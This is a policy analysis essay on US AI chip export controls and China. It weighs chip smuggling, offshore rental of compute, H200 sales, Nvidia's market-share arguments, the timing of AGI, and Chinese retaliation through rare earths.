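Suppose that China's effective compute grows fourfold a year whatever happens to its chips, mainly because its algorithms keep improving. After two years, it has 160 ÷ 260, or 62%, of the effective compute it would have had without the controls. To make up the difference, it must multiply its effective compute by 1.625, which at fourfold growth takes log(1.625) ÷ log(4) = 0.35 years, or about four months.

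People who expect chip denial to hold China back for years usually think that chips determine progress, or that algorithms improve only as fast as a developer can run experiments. Those who call the controls futile tend to expect Chinese researchers to keep finding or copying better algorithms however few chips they have.

The truth is probably between the two, because a company short of chips runs fewer experiments. Suppose the ban slows the growth of Chinese algorithmic efficiency from 3 times a year to 2.5 times. With the same physical shortfall, the delay at the two-year mark is then about nine months, roughly double the four or five months if algorithms were unaffected. Even a four-month delay is substantial next to an American lead of three to six months in public models.

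### Smuggled chips

In the example, smuggling continues at its old rate after the ban. In reality, it is already large and may grow when legal supply stops. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. It collected indictments and press investigations about chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated how many gray-market sellers there were in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips.

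Two cases make up nearly 90% of the known diversion. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China.

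Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In trade records collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

For premise 4, the total matters less than how smuggling responds to a ban, and one episode is suggestive. After the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips over the next three months. Epoch counts these as about 44,000 H100-equivalents, because many were powerful B200s. China had legally bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s since 2024, or about 44,000 a quarter if these were spread evenly over five quarters.

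By this measure, smuggling roughly matched the lost H20 sales. It probably didn't replace them fully, since some of the smuggling would have happened anyway and the measure ignores the H20's main strength, its fast memory. The H20 was also a weak chip, so replacing several hundred thousand H200s a year would take a much larger smuggling operation, which would be easier to notice.

In the example, smuggling would have to rise sixfold, from 10 units a year to 60, to cancel the ban completely. If it doubles instead, and half of the new rentals continue despite the rules, China has 200 units after two years, 23% fewer than it would have without the controls. At fourfold growth, the delay then falls from about four months to just over two.

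Smuggling also makes chips more expensive. Epoch estimates that gray-market prices are roughly one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget can buy half to two-thirds as many chips.

### How late enforcement comes

Prosecutors usually bring chip-smuggling cases long after the chips have shipped. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using mobile networks to control where chips can operate, describes several recent cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly starting in October 2022, the month of the first controls. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business in connection with more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took the same route. According to the paper, investigators in each case pieced together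 the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later.

The Megaspeed investigation has been slow too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected a site in Singapore that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The case was still open in November 2026.

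An arrest can deter the next smuggler, and closing one large route may stop tens of thousands of chips, but neither recovers chips already being used to train models in China. If AGI is two years away, a case that takes two years to build has little value beyond deterrence.

Better tracking of chips would help, but the most ambitious version is years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but don't provide a way to do so. One remedy is to build a meter into each chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before such chips are widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the same information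 and could be used immediately, though only where the companies cooperate.

### Chinese training in foreign data centers

Controls on finished chips pushed Chinese developers toward renting them. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (November 2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Such training had increased steadily since the H20 restrictions that April. A data center operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" and noted that the arrangement was legal.

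According to The Decoder, DeepSeek reportedly trained on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in Southeast Asia. ByteDance apparently planned to use its Blackwells in Malaysia, which would avoid the need for smuggling.

Nobody knows exactly how much compute China rents. King adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported and gets about 670,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Epoch's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Her upper bound is about 9 million, her estimate of all the compute that was available for rent worldwide. She thinks the lower figure is much more likely. Cloud companies could provide the actual figures, but as far as she knows they don't share them with the public or the US government.

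A ban on finished chips that still allows rentals therefore loses much of its effect within months. Long contracts make the problem harder to fix. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company.

### What the November 2026 rule can reach

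The Tencent deal is well within the new rule's scope. Its 15,000 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, total 540 million TPP, 45 times the licensing threshold. The threshold applies worldwide, including in Japan, which is not one of the five countries with additional restrictions.

Chips that are already in a foreign data center are harder to control than new shipments. An operator that ignores the deadline mainly risks having trouble buying American chips later. That risk matters more to a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation than to one that plans to keep renting out its existing chips for another five years. Operators may also fight the bureau over past deals, since Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of those deals contestable.

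A Chinese company could also rent 15,000 B200s by spreading them across 46 data centers that do not share resources, with about 330 in each, just under the threshold. This arrangement would be useless for one very large training run but workable for small experiments and for serving users. Operators would have to find that many sites without other large Chinese customers, because the threshold applies to all such customers combined.

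How soon chip controls take effect will depend heavily on enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the government has not established how much new licensing requirements would reduce diversion, compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The Commerce Department can pressure foreign governments. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, additional license requirements or the blacklisting of their companies.

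The rule's early effect could therefore range from very little to a sudden loss of several hundred thousand chips. The first good evidence will be the number of licenses the bureau grants to existing data centers by February.

### New sales are slow too

If new controls come too late to matter, new sales may too. Between President Trump's announcement on the H200 in December 2025 and the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, who had sought more than 3.4 million. But the government tables behind the 879,000 figure, dated May 11, mark the approved sales "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

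In July, a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. China's government caused part of the delay. It granted import licenses case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

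Nearly a year after the announcement, the policy had added perhaps a few tens of thousands of chips to China's stock. Revoking those licenses now would immediately deny China very little compute, but restricting rentals could deny it a great deal.

Sales could go much faster if both governments wanted them to. A ban can only stop China's stock from growing, but a seller with enough chips can deliver several years' worth at once. The 879,000 approved chips would have increased the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate by nearly a third, and they could not have been recalled once delivered.

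Lifting old controls could also matter sooner than adding new ones. In four years, the controls in force since 2022 have reduced China's stock of chips and limited its factories. Someone can reasonably believe that a new restriction on chipmaking machines would do nothing by 2028 and still oppose lifting the restrictions on finished chips, because lifting them could give Chinese developers more compute by then. If AGI is only months away, neither decision has time to make much difference.

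### How the value of denial changes with the date of AGI

To extend the example, suppose China eventually catches up in chipmaking. Its domestic chip production stays at 20 units a year for two years, then doubles every two years, while its other sources remain as before. The last column is based on fourfold annual growth in effective compute.

| AGI arrives after | Compute without the ban | Compute with the ban | Shortfall | Months lost |
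|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 120 | 107.5 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 180 | 130 | 28% | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 260 | 160 | 38% | 4.2 |
| 4 years | 460 | 260 | 43% | 4.9 |
| 6 years | 740 | 440 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 1,940 | 1,440 | 26% | 2.6 |

A new ban does little at first because most of China's compute predates it. Its effect grows as the missing chips add up, then shrinks once Chinese factories produce enough that the lost imports and rentals are a small share of the total. The table overstates the ban's effect at the earliest dates because it leaves out the months that developers need to turn chips into a model. After one year, the shortage would limit the number of copies of a model China could run more than the model's quality.

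The late decline depends on the assumption that China catches up. If China's own production stayed at 20 units a year, the shortfall after ten years would be 56% and the delay about seven months. The forum post's author expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. Grunewald thought China would lack extreme-ultraviolet machines for at least five more years, plausibly well into the 2030s, and that today's controls could still limit its compute in the 2040s. On either view, denying chips has the most effect if AGI arrives between about 2028 and the mid-2030s, so a forecast that AGI is very near weakens premise 4.

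The best control to tighten also changes with the date:

| Control | AGI in one year | AGI in three years | AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Matters most, because refusing licenses could cut China's compute from February 2027 | Matters a great deal | Matters if China still depends on foreign chips |
| Finished chips | New limits barely affect models but reduce how many copies China can run | Matters a great deal | Matters only if the ban stays in place, since chips sold today will be obsolete |
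| Memory | New limits come too late, though those from 2024 already hurt | Matters while Chinese memory factories fall short | Matters little if those factories catch up |
| Chipmaking machines | New limits come too late, though the loss of extreme-ultraviolet machines still limits Chinese chips | New limits are only starting to reduce chip production | Matters most, unless China builds equivalent machines |

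## Estimating what chip sales gain, and when

Premise 5 is that the gains from selling chips to China are too small, or come too late, to outweigh the compute that denial keeps from it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of that view, discussed China in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Huang wants American companies to lead in every part of the AI industry, and he thinks denial sacrifices the chip business to protect the companies that build models. He predicted that Chinese chipmakers would grow in the market Nvidia had left, that Chinese developers would tailor their free models to Chinese chips, and that the rest of the world would eventually adopt both. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has also measured success by American technology's worldwide share.

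Supporters of selling chips for market share expect four gains. Selling to China might keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, pay for American research and take away customers that Huawei needs in order to improve. Selling around the world might make other countries dependent on American systems. Most of these gains take years, while a chip sold to a Chinese company adds to China's compute within 6 to 12 months.

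### What sales add to China's compute

The most detailed estimates come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors controls. It compares the compute each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain 1.3 to 4 times as much. That range becomes 2.1 to 6.7 times if American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, a fast and less precise kind of calculation that Nvidia's newer chips support and the H200 does not.

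The institute had already studied the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip that President Trump decided not to release to China. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues examined nine scenarios. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the American advantage was about 30-fold with no exports and about fourfold with modest ones. In the most permissive scenario, China gained more compute in 2026 than the United States did.

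These figures leave out the chips that each country already had. The institute also assumed that Chinese factories produce only 1% to 2% as much compute as American companies, and that Beijing would subsidize H200 purchases by up to $15 billion. Its most important assumption was that Chinese companies could buy whatever they wanted and could afford. The institute knew that Beijing had blocked weaker American chips but expected strong Chinese demand for the H200, which had no Chinese equivalent. Beijing then restricted the H200 too.

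The sales that Washington allowed would have changed the balance much less. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Adding the 890,000 H200s permitted under the January terms to Huawei's output would have cut that ratio to about 13. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would pay for about 89,000 H200s, some of which may not have reached the mainland.

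| Chips sold to China in 2026 | American advantage in newly made compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 to 49 times | Institute for Progress |
| None | 26 times | Epoch AI, Nvidia and Huawei only |
| 89,000 H200s | 24 times | Calculated from Epoch AI's figures |
| 890,000 H200s | 13 times | Calculated from Epoch AI's figures |
| Unlimited H200s | 1.3 to 6.7 times | Institute for Progress |
| B30As, modest sales | 4 times | Institute for Progress |
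| B30As, most permissive scenario | China gains 1.1 times as much as the United States | Institute for Progress |

The older H20 would have added less. A million H20s have about the same total processing speed as 150,000 H200s, although the H20's fast memory makes it better at running trained models than this comparison suggests.

The 890,000 H200s would have enlarged China's stock of compute by nearly a third. On the rough estimate that halving that stock sets China back about three months, the chips would have moved Chinese developers forward by a little over one month. If effective compute grows only fourfold a year, the gain is nearly two and a half months. The sale would improve the American position before AGI arrives only if its benefits by then outweighed China's gain.

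### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through a software system called CUDA. Huang told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, so a program written for CUDA can run almost anywhere. This attracts developers, and their programs give customers a reason to buy more Nvidia chips. Huang estimates that half the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that if they have to work on Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips, and buyers in India or Africa may choose Huawei because the models work without extra effort.

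Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work. It does, but that is a much smaller obstacle for a company with thousands of engineers than for a small firm. Lock-in is therefore weakest among the leading developers, whose choices matter most if AGI is near. DeepSeek, for example, failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but now runs a later model on them for its users.

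Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang said that programmers can't change chips as easily as drivers change car brands, and he cited x86 and Arm, two chip architectures that have kept their software developers for decades. Both are good examples of lasting lock-in, but in neither case was a powerful government determined to move its companies to an alternative.

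If AGI arrives in three years, this gain is small, because three years of denial would not erase Chinese developers' habit of using CUDA. They already know it, and many still use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, rent abroad or got from smugglers. Over fifteen years, a new generation of engineers would learn either Nvidia's system or a Chinese one, so the gain from selling could be very large.

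Lock-in would also have to give Washington some power over China. The obvious way to use that power is to threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, since chips already sold keep working. A new cutoff takes one to two and a half years to weaken Chinese models, so a government that expects AGI in 2029 would have to carry out the threat almost immediately after the sales.

### Revenue for American research

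More revenue lets Nvidia spend more on research and on expanding its supply. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar cycle for a country's AI industry, in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue to pay for more research.

Estimates of the revenue at stake vary because they measure different things. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, reported that Huang saw a $50 billion opportunity in China. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put Chinese demand for H200s at $40 billion to $50 billion if nothing limited supply. The largest recent estimate, reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), is about rentals. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on remote access to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next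 year.

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's opportunity in China, according to Huang in 2025 | $50 billion |
| Chinese demand for H200s with unlimited supply (TechInsights) | $40 to $50 billion |
| The 890,000 H200s allowed in January 2026, at $27,000 each | $24 billion |
| Licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| Possible loss in 2027 from the rule on remote access (Jefferies) | $44 to $62 billion |

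The $24 billion is closer to a one-time sum than a yearly income, because the cap depends on all the H200s shipped to American customers since the chip's launch, and those customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. The US government would also take 25%. The $2.4 billion quarter was about 4% of the $60 billion a quarter that Nvidia was making in April, according to Patel.

Chip sales bring in money quickly, but that money takes longer to produce better chips. Huang has already promised a new design every year through Feynman, which is due in 2028, so research paid for by sales in 2027 would mostly improve the chips that come after it. A lack of money also doesn't seem to be holding that research back. When Patel asked why Nvidia did not develop several very different chip designs at once, Huang said that it could afford to, but "we don't have a better idea". He would put any extra money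 into the existing design.

Supporters of sales can reply that revenue also helps immediately in other ways. Nvidia promises suppliers large orders in advance, which persuades them to build more factories, and Huang expects any supply bottleneck to disappear within two or three years. Nvidia also invests in American AI companies that cannot afford enough chips. A Chinese order in 2027 could therefore give American developers more compute by 2029 or 2030.

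This argument is weaker because Nvidia does not appear to lack customers. In March 2026 Huang expected the company to sell at least $1 trillion worth of its two newest chip lines through 2027 and still fall short of demand. In November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue from the remote access rule. Her statement is consistent with Jefferies' estimate, since Nvidia could lose tens of billions of dollars in one group of sales and make the same amount by selling the chips to other customers. Sales to China would add much more to revenue if supply came to exceed demand.

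### Chips that American customers would not get

While chips are scarce, selling to China also uses materials and factory time that could have produced chips for an American laboratory. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examined this for the H200. Like newer chips, the H200 requires advanced wafers from TSMC, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging process that joins the two. Suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill. The three big memory makers had sold their entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometer wafers was three times what it could produce.

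Memory gives the clearest measure of how much processing power the United States would give up by selling H200s to China. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s instead. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce more.

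Selling H200s that already exist is different, because the Institute for Progress found only weak evidence that exporting them would deprive American buyers of anything. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer chips. Some American buyers might still have wanted the stock at a lower price, since the typical cost of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

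Nvidia then made about 250,000 more H200s for China in early 2026, and those did use scarce capacity. In March, while waiting for Beijing's approval, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips for American customers, which shows that the two chips compete for capacity.

The amount of compute the United States loses when Nvidia makes chips for China is easy to overstate. If all 890,000 permitted H200s had been newly made, the United States could have lost as many as 670,000 B200s, or about 7% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. China's stock would have grown by nearly a third. The United States would have lost more compute than China gained, but China's gain would still have caused most of the change in the lead. Displaced sales matter more as an answer to the revenue argument, because Nvidia earns little extra if a sale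 to Alibaba replaces one to Microsoft. TechInsights suggests that Nvidia could raise its prices as buyers compete, but then American developers would pay more too.

Scarcity is also a short-run problem. The new memory factories of SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production until 2027 at the earliest. But over fifteen years, Chinese orders could pay for additional factories, so a chip sold to China would not necessarily mean one fewer for the United States.

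### Taking customers from Huawei

A chipmaker's customers help finance its new factories, and their engineers find faults in its chips and software. If Nvidia sells in China, Huawei might lose both that money and that feedback. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) warns that the restrictions may be giving Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon an advantage that subsidies never could. Huang makes a similar argument. He told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and he told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public.

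Huawei's growth shows that it is benefiting from Nvidia's absence, but not that American chip sales would have stopped that growth. The Institute for Progress gives two reasons to expect such sales to have little effect on Huawei. Controls on chipmaking machines prevent Huawei from making enough chips for the Chinese market, so it can sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia sells there too. Beijing can also guarantee demand for Huawei's chips, for example by restricting American chips in critical infrastructure. If Chinese companies wanted 3 million chips and Huawei could make only 1.5 million, Nvidia could supply 900,000 without reducing Huawei's sales, and China would have 900,000 more chips.

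But how much Huawei learns also depends on who buys its chips. When DeepSeek uses them, some of the best AI engineers in China find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. If DeepSeek could buy enough H200s, Huawei might sell its own chips to a less demanding customer and improve more slowly. This is the best version of the argument that selling chips to China slows Huawei, because it holds even when Huawei can't make any more chips. But the effect takes several generations of chips to become large, and Huawei did not plan to match even the H200, a 2024 design, until the end of 2027.

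If AGI is three years away, chip sales would add to China's compute almost one for one and hardly slow Huawei down. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories became able to meet all domestic demand, because each Nvidia chip sold in China would then be more likely to replace a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress similarly considers chip restrictions the best way to preserve the American compute advantage in the short term, and tighter restrictions on chipmaking machines the best way in the long term.

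### What happened when Washington offered the H200

Events in 2026 partly tested whether China would accept dependence on American chips. By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland. On November 17, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China.

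China's government mostly kept the chips out, even though Chinese companies wanted them and demand for AI compute was growing. It was evidently willing to give up some AI progress to help its own chip industry. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, interprets the refusal the same way, according to Technopolis News.

Beijing turned away most American chips in the first year, which weakens the long-run case for selling. The two gains that depend on Chinese customers, lock-in and the slowing of Huawei, need many years to become large, and Beijing would have to tolerate American chips throughout. It seems unlikely to let its industry depend on them for fifteen years.

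We can't tell from this episode how Beijing would respond to a better offer, because the H200 was already two years old. Beijing also gave up little by refusing it while Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If the November rule makes those chips much harder to access and Beijing still refuses the H200 in 2027, that refusal will be better evidence.

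One year also cannot show how China would have behaved without the earlier controls. Washington had stopped sales of the H20 only months before it offered the H200, so Chinese officials had good reason to think it might cut off supplies again. Huang believes the controls pushed China toward its own chips. China's refusal of the H200 is consistent with that, but it does not settle whether selling chips now could reverse that shift.

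Nvidia's own withdrawal is harder to interpret because Kress gave no reason for it and did not say whether it was permanent. She announced it a day after the government issued the rule on remote access and a week after Huang's resignation. Beijing's refusal may have been decisive, but AsiaOne does not report that it was.

### Selling to the rest of the world

The fourth gain comes mainly from customers outside China. A country that fills its data centers with Nvidia chips trains its engineers to use them and signs long contracts with the companies that run them, which makes changing suppliers expensive. Washington may then gain influence over that country's technical standards and over who uses its computers. Huang cites telecommunications as a warning, because he thinks American policy drove American equipment makers out of most of the world.

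Building this position does not require sales to China. Huawei can hardly supply its home market, so it will have few chips to sell to Brazil or Saudi Arabia for the next several years. Patel doubted that it could compete abroad even later, because the factories making Nvidia's chips would be several generations ahead. Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people think. He said the transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell chips were only about 75% better than the previous generation's, while the complete systems were 50 times better. If he is right, Huawei could become a serious exporter despite inferior factories, though it would still need to make enough chips.

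The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined exports to willing partners with denial to adversaries. Selling chips to China could weaken the exports to partners. The Institute for Progress points out that Chinese cloud companies with plenty of H200s could win foreign customers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia would then gain share in the world chip market while American companies lost share in the cloud market.

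Sales abroad might also matter before AGI arrives. When Patel argued that the next few years would be critical, Huang answered that this made it more important to have the world's models built on American technology during those years. AGI may reach many users as an update to services they already use. If Brazilian hospitals already run an American AI system, they might adopt an American AGI within weeks. Hospitals that had chosen a Chinese system would probably get a Chinese AGI instead, even if it arrived six months later.

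This is the best reason to value market share when AGI is near, but it is a stronger reason to sell AI services than chips, because Chinese models run on Nvidia's chips too. It is also a stronger reason to sell to Brazil than to China. Patel asked how building on American technology would stop a Chinese company with a more capable model from launching cyberattacks, and Huang conceded, "There's no guarantee either way."

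### The conflict in Southeast Asia

The American goals of denying chips to China and selling them to the rest of the world conflict when third countries rent their chips to Chinese companies. Parekh, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes data centers in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government had largely chosen this arrangement, and had good reasons to, because it brought Nvidia revenue and put American hardware in a region where Huawei would like to sell.

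TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the dispute behind the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials accused the Commerce Department of delaying action on chip exports. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce normally drafts such rules.

Nvidia had begun to restrict the business before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly telling buyers in the region that they can't fill existing orders. Some data center operators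 with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

Some of these operators may turn to other chipmakers, as the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens warned in Technopolis News. That would reduce the dependence the United States wants to create. The immediate danger is limited because Huawei has few chips to sell. The longer-term damage could be greater if Malaysian companies conclude that an American supplier may abandon an order at any time.

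Washington could reduce the conflict by quickly licensing local operators that have no large Chinese customers, but it cannot eliminate the conflict because much of the region's demand comes from China. Critics of Nvidia quoted by Technopolis News attribute as much as 20% of the company's revenue to China-linked demand, and denying China rented chips means losing some of that revenue.

### The gains at three years and at fifteen

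If AGI arrives in three years, premise 5 is fairly strong against direct sales to China, because the gains that depend on Chinese customers would barely have begun and Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. The premise is weaker against sales to other countries, which could speed the adoption of American AI without giving China much compute, provided that Chinese companies cannot rent the chips. If AGI arrives in fifteen years, all four gains have time to grow, but two of them require cooperation from the Chinese government, which has so far refused.

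The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Gain from selling | Time to a large effect | AGI in three years | AGI in fifteen years | Needs sales to China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers stay on Nvidia's software | 5 to 10 years | Small, since Chinese developers already know it | Large if Beijing allows it | Yes, for Chinese developers |
| Revenue pays for research and factories | 2 to 5 years | Small while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes | Substantial once chips are plentiful | Only if other customers buy too few |
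| Huawei learns more slowly | 5 years or more | Very small while its factories limit its sales | Substantial if Beijing lets Nvidia compete | Yes, to affect its home market |
| Other countries depend on American systems | 1 to 3 years for adoption, longer for dependence | Possibly important for AI services | Large | No |

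## Allowing for China's response to denial

In the six premises, withholding chips delays Chinese models by a few months and changes nothing else. But Chinese officials could respond in ways that harm the United States more than the delay helps it. Premise 5 covers this harm in principle, because selling the chips would avoid it. But the usual estimates of what is at stake, such as those from Jefferies and TechInsights, count only revenue.

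### Why an early date raises the stakes in Beijing too

An American official who accepts premise 2 has a reason to favor denial, because a lead of a few months could bring a lasting advantage. But a Chinese official who also accepts it must think that being a few months behind could mean lasting subordination, and so will be willing to sacrifice more to defeat denial. If both officials instead expect AGI in 2045, denial is a costly nuisance that China has almost twenty years to overcome.

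The expected date of AGI also affects which responses are useful to China. Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones takes many years, so it offers little to a government that expects AGI in 2029. Theft, sabotage and trade pressure can work in weeks or months. If China's leaders became convinced that AGI was near, they would have reason to rely less on replacing chips, which is their slowest and most peaceful response, and more on these dangerous ones.

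In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If they play only once, both choose sabotage. Real governments interact repeatedly, however, and the fear of later punishment can restrain them.

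That fear weakens as AGI approaches. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each country, mutual sabotage is worth 1, and sabotaging a restrained rival is worth 5. (These are textbook numbers, not Root's.) A country that sabotages first gains 2 points this year and loses 2 in every later year as its rival retaliates. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and ending the contest, the country can expect nine more years of retaliation, so restraint is the better choice. At 60%, it can expect only two-thirds of a year, so sabotage is. This result requires the strong form of premise 2. If rivalry continues after AGI, as Anthropic expects, so does the threat of retaliation.

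Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge open war unlikely in absolute terms, and think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, puts the odds highest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the first country's advantage to last. Those are roughly the beliefs in premise 2. The country with a monopoly to preserve would probably be the United States, so very successful denial could give Beijing good reason to fear an American attack.

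### What denial tells Beijing

Denial can also show Chinese officials what Washington considers decisive. The November 2026 rule on remote access may cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars, whereas an American speech about the importance of AI costs almost nothing, so the rule is much better evidence that the US government thinks compute matters. An official who had regarded advanced chips as one industrial input among many might reconsider.

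The official vocabulary could reinforce this. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule as one about "American Super Intelligence Technology". In Washington the phrase now means ordinary AI, but Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) repeated it without explaining it. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that the United States was protecting a superintelligence project.

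The signal is ambiguous, though. The same administration had approved large chip sales to China months earlier, and it issued the rule days after a scandal at Nvidia, so Chinese officials could put the change down to domestic politics. They have also had four years to draw conclusions from the first controls, in October 2022, and probably learn less from another restriction than they did from those.

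### Rare earths and trade retaliation

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used to make strong magnets for car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It has already used its control of such materials to respond to American chip policy. On December 3, 2024, one day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

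A larger confrontation began in late September 2025, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, Beijing announced a licensing system for rare earths that would have covered even foreign products containing small amounts of them. Uses in advanced chips and military AI would have been reviewed case by case. Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year, which gave Beijing good reason to conclude that retaliation works.

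Retaliation of this kind also works fast. China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, and in May a shortage of magnets led Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. A ban on finished chips takes 12 to 30 months to weaken Chinese models, so retaliation would hurt the United States long before denial helped it. The direct harm to American AI would probably be modest, because chipmakers need only small quantities of rare earths and can stockpile them. The danger is that carmakers and arms manufacturers would pressure Washington into dropping the chip controls before they had much effect.

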